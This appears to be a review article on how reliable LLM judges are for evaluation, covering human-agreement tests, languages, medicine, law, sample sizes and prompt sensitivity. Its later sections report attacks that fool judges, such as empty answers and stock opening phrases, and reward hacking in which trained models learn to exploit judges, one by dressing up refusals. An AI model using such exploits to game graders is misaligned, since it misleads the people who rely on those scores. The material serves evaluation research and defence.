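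A pass applies only to the combination of model, prompt and task that was tested. On the summaries in SummEval, GPT-4o-mini did not beat any annotators with the basic prompt, but it beat 77% of annotators on average when the prompt included four worked examples. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed when rating colour, but the models did poorly on shape.

The alt-test also assumes that the sampled items represent the rest and that the annotators' collective opinion is a good proxy for the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the task is to choose a category, a judge that always reproduces the majority vote gets the best possible result. The weaknesses of majority labels therefore affect the test too. If the annotators prefer long answers, a judge with the same preference has an advantage. If the annotation form made them choose one answer, the test can't detect that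 another was also acceptable.

### Testing without a fixed group of annotators

The alt-test requires a record of who gave each label and enough labels from each person. Crowdsourced datasets often have neither. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of their 20 datasets didn't meet the requirements of the alt-test and a similar earlier method. Their own test doesn't use the annotators' identities. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each item, then replaces one of the three with the model's label. It measures agreement before and after the replacement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but works with any number of raters.

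The model passes if, with 95% confidence, agreement falls by no more than a tenth of the human disagreement. If people's alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha must be above 0.56 with the same confidence. In simulations with 200 items, 98% of models that were more accurate than the annotators passed, compared with fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, 88% of the more accurate models still passed.

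Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on text, images, audio and video. When prompted to reason step by step, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35.3%). Counting each model's best prompt raised this to 95 (47.3%), though trying up to five prompts on the same items gives a model extra chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

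High human agreement didn't guarantee that models would pass. On a dataset about loneliness, the alpha among people was 0.90, but replacing one label in three with a model's lowered it to 0.61 at best. No model passed on that dataset or on the ones about persuasion and hate speech. A team can't infer from a model's general ability that it will be a good annotator for a particular task.

One dataset, CIFAR-10H, allowed a check against known answers. It contains small photographs of objects with verified labels, which human annotators got right 94% of the time. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, 8 passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when each item has one right answer, but it doesn't extend to essays or conversations, where people may disagree for good reasons.

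When people barely agree, even random labels can pass the test. Replacing one of three raters with random labels leaves only one of the three pairs intact, so alpha falls to about a third of its original value. If people's alpha is 0.60, it drops by about 0.40, which is ten times the margin, but if it is 0.05, it drops by only about 0.03, which is within the margin of 0.095. In simulations, random labels never passed when people's alpha was above 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when people's alpha is at least 0.2.

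That rules out some of the tasks for which evaluators most want a judge. Most of the datasets of preferences between generated outputs scored below 0.2, including those for images (0.12) and video (0.04). A model can also pass the test by following the larger of two annotator groups while misrepresenting the smaller one. If evaluators know which group each annotator belongs to, they can run the test within each group.

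Both tests compare the judge with a single annotator, but many evaluators want to replace the whole panel. Different people's mistakes partly cancel out when their labels are combined, whereas a judge repeats the same bias on thousands of items. A judge that passes may therefore still push a system's total score up or down. Evaluators can use human labels, if they have them, to estimate and correct for that shift.

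## Does a judge that works in one language or field work in another?

Published tests of judges mostly use general questions in English, and their results carry over poorly even between English benchmarks. When Norman and colleagues ranked their 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, 11 of them moved by at least four places. Llama 3.3 70B moved the most, falling 15 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench in the paper's table of ranks, although the abstract gives 14. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the top three on every benchmark in the table. The paper also names Claude Opus 4.6 as doing so, but the table ranks it fourth on RewardBench.

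Some of these changes in rank are exaggerated because the MT-Bench scores are close together. The judges in 7th to 17th place have kappas between 0.457 and 0.430. With 2,391 pairs, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.015, so an error of 0.027, less than two standard errors, could move a judge ten places. On JudgeBench, the kappas range from 0.271 to 0.875, and a change of 0.027 would move a judge two places at most, although the standard error is about 0.04 because the benchmark has only 350 pairs.

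Noise doesn't explain all the differences between the benchmarks' rankings of judges. The JudgeBench and RewardBench rankings correlate at 0.89, but the MT-Bench ranking correlates with either at only about 0.50. Three generations of OpenAI models also score almost the same on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have kappas of 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457, compared with 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one that records preferences and one that records correctness. That is a sensible minimum, but all three of their benchmarks are in English.

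### Consistency across languages

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used judges across several languages or in low-resource languages (those with little data for training models). Twenty-three of them compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, sometimes only English. Eight of the other ten did none of the checks that the review counts, and three of those eight judged low-resource languages. Boughorbel and Hawasly (2023), for example, translated MT-Bench into Arabic and had GPT-4 judge the answers, relying on GPT-4's 85% agreement with people in English.

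Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judges, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, on five datasets covering 25 languages in total. Each dataset has the same content in several languages, so a consistent judge should give the same verdict in all of them. They treated each language as a separate rater and measured agreement between them with Fleiss's kappa. They report an average of about 0.3, but their detailed results average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for scores from 1 to 5.

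These kappas make some judges look less consistent than they were. Every answer in the test was a correct reference answer, so a good judge would accept nearly all of them, which pushes chance agreement close to 1. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers on a reading-comprehension dataset and got a kappa of 0.14, yet its verdicts in any two languages matched on about 96% of items. Judges really were inconsistent on mathematics problems, where the kappas and acceptance rates imply that GPT-4o's verdicts on the same correct answer differed between two languages about 20% of the time, and Llama's about 41%.

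Judges matched their own English verdicts better in European languages than in low-resource ones. On the reading-comprehension dataset, Cohen's kappa between English and Spanish or German verdicts ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. On the mathematics dataset, where agreement was generally lower, one judge's kappa between English and Telugu verdicts was 0.002. Neither larger models nor extra multilingual training reliably improved agreement.

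Agreement with people also depends on the language. According to the multilingual review, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with human raters in ten Indian languages and found an average Fleiss's kappa of 0.49 for pairwise verdicts and 0.31 for scores on single answers. Agreement on single answers was especially low in Bengali and Odia. Pairwise verdicts from people and from GPT-4 still produced fairly similar leaderboards, because many errors on individual answers cancelled out. In a nine-language study that the review also cites, GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people when the human raters disagreed, most of all in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts.

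### Judging in English

Judges tend to be most accurate when the whole comparison is in English. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, translated the 419 LLMBar pairs into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. Four judges changed 10.7% to 14.4% of their verdicts, and all four were most accurate in English. The MiniMax judges in the jury study changed about as many verdicts on LLMBar when the answers swapped places, so some of Yin's reversals may have occurred with any small change.

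Higher accuracy in English doesn't mean that judges prefer English answers. When Yin showed them an answer and its translation, they mostly declared a tie, and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often. But *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found strong preferences when it tested other judges on questions in various languages. Some, such as Aya-Expanse-32B, almost always preferred the English answer, and others almost always preferred the answer in the question's language. An evaluator who compares answers in different languages therefore needs to test the particular judge for language preference.

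An English reference answer may also help. Doddapaneni and colleagues (2025), whose study is also in the multilingual review, trained a small Llama judge for six languages, including Hindi, Telugu and German. Its agreement with GPT-4o's scores (kappa) was 0.69 to 0.75 with an English reference, 0.59 to 0.73 with a reference in the language of the task, and 0.63 to 0.68 without one. The English reference helped the judge imitate GPT-4o, but may not have brought it closer to what native speakers think.

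### Why agreement drops

If a judge agrees with people less in Bengali than in English, it may be weak in Bengali, and another judge may do better. Cruz Blandón and colleagues (2025), also in the review, found that a GPT model was the best judge in English but that Qwen2.5-32B was best in German, French and Spanish. A judge also has to be good at the task. Aya-Expanse was built for multilingual use, but Fu and Liu found it especially inconsistent on mathematics.

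When a judge's verdict changes after translation, the test item may be at fault rather than the judge. An instruction to avoid the letter "e" becomes a different task in Chinese, and a translation can turn the better answer into the worse one, in which case the judge should reverse its verdict. Bilingual readers can catch these cases by checking whether the original labels still hold for the translated items.

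In translated tests, the same answer also counts as best in every language, so these tests can't detect cultural differences in what people value. Watts and colleagues found that judges agreed less with people on answers involving culturally specific details. Researchers can find this problem only by using labels from the intended audience.

Where human labels are scarce, researchers often measure a judge's consistency across languages instead, but a judge can be consistent and wrong. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), one judge's verdicts agreed more across languages on a dataset where 56% of them were correct (kappa 0.55) than on another where 74% were (kappa 0.24). *BabelJudge* (2026) offers a partial substitute for human labels by damaging a good reference answer in one of five ways and testing whether the judge prefers the original regardless of which answer is shown first. This shows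 whether the judge notices deliberate faults in a given language, but not whether it shares the preferences of that language's speakers.

### Medicine

Judges agree with medical experts most closely on narrow tasks. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), which covers 49 studies, reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as extracting information from records, and 0.64 to 0.79 on summaries and reports.

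Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, tested newer judges on harder tasks. They assembled 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers by clinicians and AI models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 scored the answers with the same published rubrics. On the first and third tasks in the table, a judge counted as agreeing with the physicians if its score was within one point of theirs on a scale of 0 to 5. On the others, its score had to be within 10% of the maximum score.

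| Task | Physicians with one another | Best judge with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of published hospital cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Emergency-department diagnosis | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Decisions about treatment and care | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

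No judge was best on every task. On diagnostic reasoning, Gemini agreed with physicians on 68% of answers, GPT-5 on 30% and Claude on 28%. Much of this gap is probably due to harsher grading by GPT-5 and Claude, which gave average scores of 59% and 57%, while physicians and Gemini both averaged 74%. A judge that scores answers 15 points too low will usually fall outside a 10-point margin of agreement, even if it ranks the answers correctly.

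A judge's severity also varied from task to task. Claude scored the published hospital cases 17 points lower than physicians did, but the emergency cases 4 points higher. Adding 17 points to all its scores would have closed the first gap but widened the second to 21 points.

Buckley and colleagues then trained a smaller open model, Qwen3-32B, on 2 to 46 physician-scored cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 points on all five tasks. On diagnostic reasoning, training on 93 scored answers from just two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%. Putting five scored examples in the prompt was less dependable, and lowered agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%. The trained judge learns the standards of one group of physicians, including any biases.

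Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. For comparison, 149 physicians assessed pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, including 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool. The answers came from OpenEvidence and the same three models.

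The judges generally agreed with physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but not on the order of the rest. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, averaged 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. Physicians ranked GPT-5.5 last on all five criteria, but it rated its own answers much more highly, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in their three judges, so the self-preference here may be specific to GPT-5.5 or to pairwise judging.

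The correlations are imprecise because four systems form only six pairs on each criterion, and physicians rated some of the systems almost equally. On accuracy, Claude's share of wins minus losses was −1.5% and Gemini's was −2.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. Physicians also agreed only modestly with one another, with weighted kappas of 0.23 to 0.38 on four criteria and 0.09 on how easy an answer was to verify. OpenEvidence itself ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed it. The finding that GPT-5.5 rated its own answers too highly is firmer, because physicians clearly ranked those answers last.

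### Law

LLM judges can miss faults in legal work that experts notice. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked other models' answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam. Although it had the marking criteria and a correct analysis, it gave higher marks than the official committee and largely missed the legal and logical faults the committee found.

In some studies, judges do better on concrete points than on general quality. The multilingual review describes a test by Rolshoven and colleagues (2025) in which DeepSeek-V3 and lawyers scored summaries of Swiss court rulings. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.27 to 0.30 on concrete points, such as the legal articles cited, and 0.07 on subjective ones, such as clarity. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) splits each case into issues and checks whether the answer covers each one and reaches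 the right conclusion. On 44 problems, strong Gemini and GPT judges agreed well with Korean lawyers, but weaker open models did not.

The pattern doesn't always hold. *AppellateGen* (2026) compared an LLM judge with four legal experts on 50 appeal cases and found a correlation of 0.71 on logical reasoning but only 0.45 on consistency with the facts.

Low agreement between an LLM judge and experts can also reflect disagreement among the experts. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), LLM judges' kappas with legal experts were 0.229 to 0.358 on how satisfied the parties would be. The experts' kappa with one another was 0.344, so the best judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves.

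### How many local labels are enough?

Because a judge's performance varies so much between tasks, evaluators need to check it on their own material. If a judge agrees with people on a share p of n randomly chosen items, the 95% margin of error is about

±1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

| Labelled items | Margin at 50% agreement | Margin at 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | ±11 points |
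| 100 | ±10 points | ±8 points |
| 200 | ±7 points | ±6 points |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±4 points |

*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) likewise gives a margin of about 10 points for 100 items, and *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) reports 6 to 8 points for groups of 159 to 183. A hundred items are enough to reject a poor judge, but not to choose between two good judges whose agreement differs by 3 points.

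Kappa is less precise. *AppellateGen* reports a kappa of 0.452 for the judge's predictions of how appeals ended. With 50 cases and two equally common outcomes, the margin of error would be about 0.25, so the true value could be between 0.2 and 0.7.

These sample sizes apply to each language or specialty the evaluator wants a separate result for. A margin of 8 points in each of ten languages takes about 1,000 labelled items in total. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) had 200 human-checked responses, which were generally too few for reliable estimates in individual categories. The same items can be used for several criteria, but people need to score each criterion separately. *AI Consilium* (2026), a medical benchmark, warns that a judge may agree with physicians on factual completeness but not on safety.

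Several answers to one case also provide less information than the same number to different cases, because a judge that misunderstands the case may misjudge them all. Suppose a test has ten answers to each of ten cases, and the judge's errors within a case have a correlation of 0.3. By the formula Kohli used for juries, the 100 answers provide as much information as 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 27 independent ones. At 80% agreement, the margin of error grows from 8 percentage points to 15.

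The labels should come from people whose opinion matters for the intended use, such as native speakers of the right dialect or physicians in the relevant specialty. Two or three people should label each item, so that the evaluator can tell how much they disagree. A single annotator's stated confidence is a poor substitute. The annotator in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* reported high confidence on 199 of the 200 responses.

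*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises evaluators to choose the items at random and to tune the judge prompt on different ones. Even a small change made after reading where the judge and people disagreed can fit the judge to those items and hide its errors on the rest. If the squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's is below 0.2, the guide recommends using the human scores alone or improving the judge and testing it on new items. DeepSeek-V3's scores for the Swiss summaries had an overall correlation of 0.26 with the lawyers' scores, which gives a squared correlation of 0.07, well below 0.2.

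*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that a study is more efficient if it collects more human ratings for the types of item on which the judge predicts people's ratings poorly. Evaluators with a budget for only a few labels can use a small pilot to identify those types, then choose items at random within each one.

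## How easily can an answer mislead a judge?

A judge that agrees well with people on a random sample of answers may still fail on answers that look better than they are. Some answers mislead by accident, such as a fluent reply to a slightly different question. Others come from a person trying to raise the score, or from a training process that rewards whatever the judge accepts. These are harder to account for than the accidental cases because they become more common once they work.

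### Fluent answers to the wrong question

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, the set of 419 difficult answer pairs used in several of the studies above. In each pair, only one answer follows the instruction. For one pair, the instruction is to say what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017. The right answer is a single sentence about an independence referendum, while the wrong one is a long paragraph on Catalonia's culture, economy and politics that leaves out what happened that day.

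A hundred of the pairs come from existing preference data. Zeng and colleagues designed the other 319, the adversarial pairs, to be misleading. For the largest group, they paired a weaker model's answer to the instruction with a usually better-written answer to a similar but different instruction. They then had four ChatGPT-based judges compare each adversarial pair in both orders, dropped any pair for which most of the eight verdicts were right, and checked the rest by hand. Two experts agreed on 57 of 60 adversarial pairs (95%), so the right answer is rarely in dispute.

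The table shows how often four judges with a plain prompt chose the right answer. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 82.0% | 60.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 77.0% | 32.6% |
| ChatGPT | 79.0% | 32.0% |

A judge scores below chance when it relies on a cue that usually favors the wrong answer. Suppose a judge correctly identifies which answer follows the instruction in 30% of pairs, and otherwise picks the more polished one. If the polished answer is the right one in 70% of ordinary pairs, the judge gets 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 79% of them right. If the polished answer is always wrong in adversarial pairs, the judge gets only 30% of those right. A judge that relies mostly on polish can therefore score well on ordinary pairs but fail when the more polished answer is the worse one.

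The filtering also lowered ChatGPT's score, because it kept the pairs that ChatGPT-based judges tended to get wrong. But Llama 2 wasn't used in the filtering and did just as badly, so the weakness wasn't unique to ChatGPT.

Better judge prompts helped the stronger judge more. Rules that prioritised how well an answer followed the instruction, combined with criteria and a reference answer written by the judge, raised accuracy on the adversarial pairs to 82.8% for GPT-4 but only 38.9% for ChatGPT. GPT-4 scored 80.8% with the rules alone, but asking it to explain its reasoning before the verdict lowered this to 76.6%, because the explanations often favoured the more polished answer. Newer models have long since replaced all these judges.

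*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes a 2024 benchmark that deliberately damaged the facts, reasoning or coherence of answers. Judges also tended to overlook these harmful edits.

### Answers built to raise a score

Some judges accept answers with no content, even when given the correct answer for comparison. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such responses, including single punctuation marks and stock opening phrases with nothing after them. On a set of questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51%, GPT-4o 10%, and OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 less than 1%. Larger models were not always harder to fool, since Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 9%.

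The judge prompt probably matters as much as the model. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) gave the same Qwen2.5-72B a detailed rubric and a reference answer for each school science question. The model rejected more than 90% of constant answers, including some that asked for a high mark. Their rubric had separate labels for irrelevant and off-topic answers, whereas Zhao and colleagues asked for a yes or no. The questions also differed, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference in results.

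Deng and colleagues also mention an earlier finding that a model could achieve high win rates on automatic leaderboards by giving the same uninformative answer to every prompt. A second version of Arena-Hard, one of these leaderboards, has since come out with newer judges.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents the broadest comparison, a benchmark called RobustJudge that was later extended to newer models such as GPT-5. It applies 15 kinds of attack to deliberately poor answers in translation, summarisation, coding, reasoning and other tasks. On translation, the strongest attack succeeded in an average of 94.6% of pointwise tests and 51.1% of pairwise tests across four judges.

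In the pointwise figure, an attack counts as a success if the judge's score rises by any amount relative to an automatic measure of the answer's quality, so it can succeed when the judge's score stays the same and the measured quality falls. In the pairwise figure, an attack counts as a success when the judge fails to prefer the good reference answer, which also happens without any attack. Each pair appears in both orders, so a judge that always picked the first answer would fail half the time.

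Across ten judges, the average success rate of seven attacks on pointwise scoring ranged from 62% against JudgeLM-13B, a model trained for judging, to 92% against gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 83% of the time but raised its scores by only about 1.2 points out of 10, net of changes in measured quality. Neither training for judging nor stronger reasoning consistently protected judges.

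The judge prompt made a large difference in the pairwise tests. Under one attack, Mistral-7B failed on 37.5% of comparisons with a plain prompt and 96.3% with the prompt from Arena-Hard. For Llama-3.1-8B, the Arena-Hard prompt was the safest, with no failures, while a prompt from Google led to failures on 73.3%. Li and colleagues then searched for a more robust prompt. The one they found did best for Mistral and Qwen, but for OpenChat, the model they had tuned it on, the average failure rate over three attacks was 6.1%, compared with 2.1% for the Arena-Hard prompt. Their claim that it consistently beat the existing prompts therefore doesn't quite hold.

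Few of these tests include judges released in 2026. One exception is *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, November 2026), in which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted essentially only one of 14 types of empty or misleading answer. Newer judges may be much harder to mislead with known tricks, but that is weak evidence that they would resist tricks nobody has found yet.

### What happens when developers optimise against a judge

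In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that were rewarded most. If the reward is a judge's verdict, training favours whatever the judge accepts, including answers it accepts by mistake. A model can therefore learn to mislead a judge without anyone designing an attack. Zhao and colleagues discovered the empty answers when one of their training runs collapsed and the model produced little else.

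Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B answered the problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and was trained to prefer those it had accepted. The share of answers that a judge passes is

pass rate = a × t + (1 − a) × f

where a is the share of answers that are correct, t is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Training raised the pass rate from 72% to 94%, while a stayed at about 20%. In one run, f rose from 65% to 91% and t stayed at 96%. These figures imply that the judge's verdicts were right about 48% of the time before training and 27% afterwards, although the judge itself hadn't changed.

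Optimising systems against a judge is a problem for reproducibility because the judge's agreement with people is measured on the answers in a validation sample. Once developers have trained systems against that judge, another team can reproduce a score by using the same version, prompt and settings, but the old agreement figure no longer indicates how accurate the score is.

Zhou's experiment was set up to leave plenty of room for error by having the model answer without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the model could reason and got about 84% right, the gap was only 9 points. In a repeat with Gemma-3-12B, three of five runs showed the inflation.

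Selection can have the same effect without any training. When Zhou let a judge choose among 16 programs for each coding problem, the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%, while the gap between that share and the judge's pass rate grew from 20 to 59 points. A developer who tries many versions of a product and keeps the one with the highest judge score applies a milder form of the same pressure.

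Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that such answers can also mislead judges that played no part in the training. They taught small Qwen3 judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, trained other models against those judges, and had gpt-oss-120b score the results. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, the scores they gave climbed to the maximum while gpt-oss-120b's eventually fell. When the small judges reasoned first, both sets of scores rose, which looked like real progress.

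Of three models trained in the same way, the one based on Llama-3.1-8B scored highest. It had learned to refuse requests and surround the refusal with text that made it seem correct to a judge. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing questions, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, it scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

The small judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b did not predict the results of training against them. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.88 for a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason and 0.86 for a 4-billion-parameter judge that did.

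Lyu and colleagues studied which of a judge's flaws a model will exploit first. A model must produce a misleading answer before the judge can reward it, so they define a flaw's exposure as

exposure = N × p × f

Here N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of them that use the flaw, and f is the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 2% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time yields about 3.1 rewards per step, while one that appears in 1% and is accepted 90% of the time yields 2.3. The flaw with the highest exposure came first in all 12 main runs with exploitation, whereas the flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

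A judge's ordinary accuracy was again a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited. Of two closely related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the one with 93.3% in only one. But Lyu and colleagues had planted the flaws in the model's earlier training data. Without planting, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps, and even with it, none occurred on easy problems. The study is therefore better evidence of which known flaw will spread first than of how often exploitation occurs in practice.

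### Defences and their limits

A reference answer helps a judge that can't solve the problem, but Zhao and colleagues' results show that it isn't enough to keep the judge from being misled. They retrained two Qwen2.5 judges with 20,000 extra examples of answers that stopped after an opening sentence, all labelled wrong. On the same set of questions, the retrained judges accepted an average of at most 0.1% of the empty answers, and the smaller one still agreed closely with people (kappa 0.90). Such training works against the kind of answer it covers but may not work against others. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one flaw with a rule, and each time the model exploited a different one.

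A more general approach is to have the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the candidate's. In Zhou's test on 128 problems, a judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers after training, but one that had to write down its own answer first accepted 1.2%. This only works if the judge can solve the problem. On the coding problems, it reduced the inflation for an 8-billion-parameter judge but slightly increased it for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. It also requires a final answer to compare with the candidate's, which an essay doesn't have.

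A separate check can screen answers before they reach the judge. Li and colleagues compared eight defences on translation, where about 60% of attacks succeeded with no defence. The table shows five of them. For the two filters, the last column is the share of honest answers they let through. For the other three, it measures how well the defence preserved the judge's scores on honest answers.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Honest evaluation preserved |
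|---|---|---|
| Splitting the text into different tokens | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Second LLM that looks for attacks | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Filter for improbable text | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Markers around the answer | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Warning in the judge prompt | 61.8% | 93.0% |

The defences that stopped many attacks also disrupted honest evaluation, and the others stopped almost none. Even the second LLM, which had the best balance, blocked a third of honest answers. If it blocks one system's style more often than another's, it adds another bias. Sending flagged answers to a person is safer than failing them automatically.

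Keeping the judge secret prevents developers from optimising against it directly, but answers that mislead one judge often mislead others. After Zhou's training, acceptance of wrong answers rose by 26 points for the judge used in training, 20 for a larger Qwen model, 15 for a Gemma model and 9 for a Llama model. A hidden judge from another family thus reduces the inflation but does not remove it. Requiring judges from all three families to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers in the most favourable run. Secrecy also becomes less effective each time developers see a score. Li and colleagues tested a commercial judging service whose model and prompts are hidden, and standard attacks barely changed its scores. An attack adapted to the scores it returned misled it, but they showed this on only one answer.

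Evaluators should also record a judge's first verdict and not reopen it. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave stable verdicts when asked again neutrally, but reversed 49% of them when a follow-up message argued for the other answer. In a second test, the message backed one of the two answers regardless of which one the judge had chosen. The judges changed 19% of their verdicts, with no net movement towards the answer the message backed, so it seems to have destabilised the verdicts more than it persuaded the judges.

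Human spot checks are the most dependable way to find an exploit nobody expected. Liu and colleagues found the refusals by reading the model's answers. Checks need to cover new answers from the current system, especially high-scoring ones, because the original validation sample predates the optimisation. If 5% of accepted answers are exploits, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one, but if only 1% are, the chance falls to 39%. Reviewers also need enough time and expertise to check the content, because an answer that has become more convincing to a judge may also be more convincing to a person.

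## How much do scores depend on the wording of prompts?

Two evaluators can give the same model the same questions and report different scores because one lettered the answer options and the other numbered them. In the best-known example, from 2023, Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of the test prompts they gave LLaMA-2-13B and found a gap of 76 percentage points between scores. This was the largest gap they found, not a typical one, and newer models have long since replaced LLaMA-2-13B. Later studies have tried to measure how much of such a gap comes from the model and how much from the scorer.

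### One character between examples

Many test prompts show the model a few solved examples before the real question. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates those examples. They tried 30 separators, including a newline, a comma and a question mark, and measured accuracy on MMLU. The table summarises the 30 scores for each of the five models, all of which now have successors.

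| Model | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation in points | Best minus worst in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.8% | 3.7 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7% | 5.7 | 25.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43.4% | 6.0 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73.7% | 4.1 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 69.3% | 8.8 | 45.6 |

Qwen's gap here comes from the full results, because the paper's own summary, which gives 23.5, overlooks its lowest score.

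GPT-4o's gap is the largest, but one character causes much of it. The model scored 33.0% with a question mark between the examples, 48.9% with a colon, and between 61.0% and 78.6% with each of the other 28 separators. Excluding only the question mark lowers the gap to 29.7 points and the standard deviation to 5.7. Choosing a different separator would usually have changed GPT-4o's score by a few points, and rarely by tens of points.

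Su and colleagues conclude that the choice of separator can put any model in the lead, but their MMLU results don't support this if every model gets the same separator. Among the three smaller models, Qwen leads with 25 of the separators, Gemma with five and Llama-3.1-8B with none. Llama-3.1-8B comes first only if the others get a separator with which they score poorly. The 70-billion-parameter Llama beats all three whichever separator they share.

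The effect also depends on the benchmark. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Qwen's best and worst scores were 1.8 points apart. The larger Llama's scores varied less than the smaller one's on MMLU and ARC-Challenge but more on CommonsenseQA, where the gap was 40 points. In a separate test, a Llama-3.2-3B model that the team had fine-tuned on ordinary instruction data varied by about 1 point on MMLU. The team gives no figures for that model before fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether the training made its scores stable.

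One suggested remedy is to tell the model which character separates the examples in the prompt. This raised average scores but did not reliably make them more consistent across separators. Qwen's average on MMLU rose from 49.7% to 63.9%. Llama-3.1-8B's average on CommonsenseQA rose from 29.9% to 57.8%, but the gap between its best and worst separators widened from 29 to 46 percentage points.

### How much of the effect comes from the scorer?

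Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from faulty scoring. They had GPT-4o write 12 versions of each benchmark's prompt, with different instructions, option labels and ways of asking for the answer. Four open models and three commercial ones answered every version. They scored the answers twice, first with conventional rules and then with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, which saw the question, the correct answer and the model's response.

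Evaluations conventionally scored multiple-choice questions by log-likelihood. The harness compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and takes the highest as the model's choice, instead of using a written answer. Suppose the right option is B and the model would begin its reply with "The correct answer is B". Nearly all its probability for the first token then goes to "The". If the harness compares only the letters, the probabilities may be 0.3% for A and 0.2% for B, and it marks the question wrong. A prompt that asks for only a letter would avoid the problem, so the score changes with the wording even though the model would have given the same answer.

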